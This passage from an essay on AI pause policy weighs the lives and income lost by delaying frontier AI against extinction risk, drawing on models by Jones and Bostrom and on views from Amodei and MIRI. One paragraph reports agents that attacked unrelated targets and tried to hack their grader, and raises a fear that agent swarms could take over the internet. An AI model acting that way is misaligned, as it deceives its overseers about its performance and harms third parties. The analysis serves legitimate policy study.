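Lost income matters at least as much as lost lives if AI does only moderately well in medicine, but hardly matters if AI would end most death. On the central estimates, which implied about 8,500 extra deaths a year worldwide, the effect of a cap on biological risk is too small to change any row. The half-point of growth is much less certain, and using a model such as GATE would make the figures in the output column many times larger.

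Jones himself asks how much a country should spend on making AI safer, given that someone will build it. His rule of thumb for the share of national income s is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. He assumes the risk is 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so the country should spend almost 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

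Jones's full model gives a much larger answer. It assumes that money could eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

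Lost output is one way of paying for safety. In the five-year example, it averages 1.5% of GDP a year while the cap is in force, about $480 billion, which is well within Jones's range. But a government prepared to lose that much could instead spend it on safety research, secure data centres and monitoring, without delaying any medicine. A cap is better only if it would reduce risk more than spending $480 billion a year on these measures would. Someone who thinks safety researchers lack time more than money will probably believe a cap would.

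### How much risk extra growth is worth

Valuing every lost dollar equally gives misleading results when AI might make people many times richer. Jones deals with this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where AI raises consumption by a share g each year but also has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 6 in the United States ($250,000 against $40,000). If g is 10%, society should carry on when δ is 1%, because the yearly loss is 6%, but stop at once when δ is 2%, because the loss is 12%. Jones made up both values of δ, but they show how a small disagreement about danger can reverse the decision.

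As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar does less for them. The parameter γ controls how fast v rises. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income cuts the value of an extra dollar to them by half, and when γ is 2, by three-quarters. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

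His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Growth rises from 2% to 10%, and in some versions the yearly death rate also falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Faster growth | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
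|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ were exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1. When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a few percentage points of risk, because money can do one person only a limited amount of good. Longer life has no such limit in the model, since a year gained from medicine offsets a year lost to extinction. So the case for accepting a large risk from AI depends on medicine, and forecasts of explosive growth add little to it. MIRI's cap would leave most specialised biology models legal. If those models could deliver much of the gain in life expectancy, the remaining reason to risk training frontier models would be mostly income.

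These percentages compare using the AI with never using it, so they apply to a permanent ban. A temporary cap would forgo less of the AI's benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall, and to apply his cutoffs once it can't. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that and would accept less risk than the cutoffs in the table.

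### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only people alive today count. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may make the operation safer, but the patient could die in the meantime.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. A successful launch would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now is better than never launching when

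(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. In general, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Few people propose to launch tomorrow or never, so Bostrom's timing model is more useful. The risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, and meanwhile people die at the usual rate. If k is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, his assumptions imply waiting until the risk reaches

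(m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

If improving safety cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes 9.4 years. The table shows some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports. The figures in brackets assume that people care 3% less about each future year than about the year before it.

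| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None (29 years) | 14 years (76) | 36 years (97) |
| 10% | None | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3) | 13.8 years (15.8) | 15.9 years (17.8) |
| 50% | 7 months (8 months) | 2.6 years (2.6) | 3.9 years (3.9) | 4.6 years (4.6) | 4.9 years (4.9) |

For most combinations, the best wait is under a decade, which is why people cite Bostrom's paper against long pauses. But the assumptions in the right-hand column are close to what people who want a long halt believe. If disaster is nearly certain and safety research progresses slowly, the best wait in the model is decades, even though the model leaves out future generations.

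The paper also considers when safety research does the most good. Bostrom expects fast progress once researchers have built, but not yet deployed, a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% for the next year and then much more slowly. The best pause in that scenario is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%. He advises developers to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a while before deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A rollback cap would stop them long before they had such a system to test.

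Medical progress by other means would lengthen the pause he advises. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the ordinary death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, because people who expect to live much longer lose less by waiting. Faster trials, or an exemption for specialised biology models, would therefore save lives directly and reduce the harm from a long cap.

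Critics reply that the framework's assumptions determine its answer, because almost any gamble looks good if only people now alive matter and only superintelligence can let them live for centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and that the best timing overall depends on more than his paper covers. Others object that fast development could also hurt people alive today, through mass unemployment or a dangerous concentration of power. A third objection is that a patient consents to surgery, whereas a few companies or governments would be choosing for everyone. That is a strong reason to give the public a say, but it doesn't show which choice is better.

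The results also depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, so he tests a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. The waits lengthen only moderately, for instance from 6.7 years to 8.4 when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. But he does not tie the 1,400 years to evidence about whether anyone can reverse ageing, and modelling cannot supply that evidence.

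### Discounting, future people and who bears the loss

A discount rate reduces the weight of benefits that come later. At 3% a year, 40 more years of life count as about 18 and 1,400 years count as about 33, so the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's first model falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting generally favours a cap, because the deaths in a catastrophe could come soon and most of the medical gains would come much later. Even a drug that AI discovered this year would spend about a decade in trials, and a 3% discount would cut its value by about a quarter. A launch that would make life much better at once is an exception, because an impatient person would want it sooner.

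Counting future people affects the result more than discounting does. Extinction is a far greater loss if it includes the lives of everyone who would have been born, while a cap that lasts a few years does those later generations little harm. Jones tests a modest version that counts only as many future people as there are people today, each with twice as much life ahead. Extinction is then three times as bad, and his recommended safety spending rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With the same weights, the five-year cap in the second row of the earlier table would need to lower the risk by only 0.08 percentage points, rather than 0.23. Anyone who expects trillions of future people can justify almost any temporary delay that lowers the risk even slightly.

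Unlike a delay, a permanent ban would also deprive future people of the benefits. In the version of Jones's 2023 model with infinite consumption and γ at 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Concern for future generations therefore supports delaying AI to make it safer, but is a strong reason not to ban it permanently.

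Barnett replies that people rarely appeal to the next billion years when they make decisions about anything other than AI, and he sees no reason to do so for AI. But people can care about extinction without looking that far ahead, since most parents want their grandchildren to have a future. Some utilitarians also doubt these calculations, because extinction would destroy less of the future than they assume if AI systems replaced humanity and led valuable lives of their own. Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or care about anything worthwhile.

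Even among people alive today, some would lose much more from delay than others. An American man of 25 has about a 4% chance of dying before he is 45, so he would lose little from a twenty-year wait for better medicine, while a man of 80 would almost certainly die before it arrived. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to accept a risk of catastrophe, because higher consumption would improve their lives more. An average over the whole population hides these differences in age and income. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

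### How likely the catastrophe is

If p is the chance of catastrophe without a cap and r is the fraction of that chance the cap removes, the cap is worthwhile when p × r exceeds the loss from delay, in percentage points. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of p was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If p is 5%, the five-year cap with a loss of 0.23 points has to remove about a twentieth of the risk. If AI would otherwise have ended nearly all death, the loss is 4.5 points and the cap has to remove nine-tenths of the risk. A twenty-year cap would then mean a loss of 19 points and could be worthwhile only if p were above 19%.

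Estimates of r are even less certain than those of p. Some observers believe that a well-timed slowdown of five years could remove a large part of the danger, while others doubt that any delay would remove more than a very small part. The value of r could also be negative. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, which could happen if, for example, the work moved to secret military projects.

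A cap has some value even if it only postpones the risk. Delaying a 5% chance of death by five years gives each person a quarter of a year of expected life, worth about $62,000 at $250,000 per year of life. The five-year cap with a 10% medical share costs about $23,000 per American, so it would be worth its cost, provided the catastrophe would otherwise have come soon. If AI would have ended nearly all death, the cap would cost about $450,000 per person, more than the delay is worth.

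### An extra year or two, or decades

Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). He sees little point in the pauses proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers have real failures to study. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

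In his November essay, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. He proposes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI improves AI. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and he rejects the view that the odds are fixed. In the terms used here, he believes r can be large without a halt.

On his own medical forecast, even this short delay would lead to many deaths. If half of all deaths are preventable only with better models, a two-year delay would lose about 68 million lives, or 0.8% of the world's population. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should accept that delay if it removes more than a twelfth of the risk. The same person should reject a thirty-year delay, which would lose more than a billion lives, or 12% of the population, because even eliminating the whole 10% risk would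 not offset that loss.

How long a delay should last depends on how much risk each further year removes. If half of all deaths are preventable, another year of delay means preventable deaths equal to about 0.41% of the population, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.41 percentage points. If a tenth of deaths are preventable, the threshold is 0.083 points. The table counts every death equally and excludes future people.

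| Starting chance of extinction | Yearly fall in that chance | Share of deaths preventable | Years of delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Halves | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 1% | 50% | None |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 19 |
| 95% | 1% | 50% | 84 |

A delay of decades can therefore make sense either to someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely or to someone who thinks frontier AI would do only a little for medicine. The second person could hold a fairly ordinary estimate of the danger.

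MIRI relies on the first. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the default path has a high likelihood of catastrophe (this is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not Matthew Barnett). Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until development can proceed without such risks. By that standard, a year or two is enough only if researchers solve the problem in that time. Otherwise, restarting on a fixed date would bring the danger back with most of the work still to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

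The cap may affect how much the risk falls each year. Amodei and Bostrom both expect safety research to go fastest when researchers can study very capable systems. Under MIRI's ceiling, researchers could keep studying the models that existed at signing, but nothing stronger, so progress might slow once they had learned most of what they could from those models. Each further year of delay would then reduce the risk by less, while just as many lives would be lost. MIRI objects to allowing stronger systems for research because someone would have to build them first, and one of them might cause the catastrophe.
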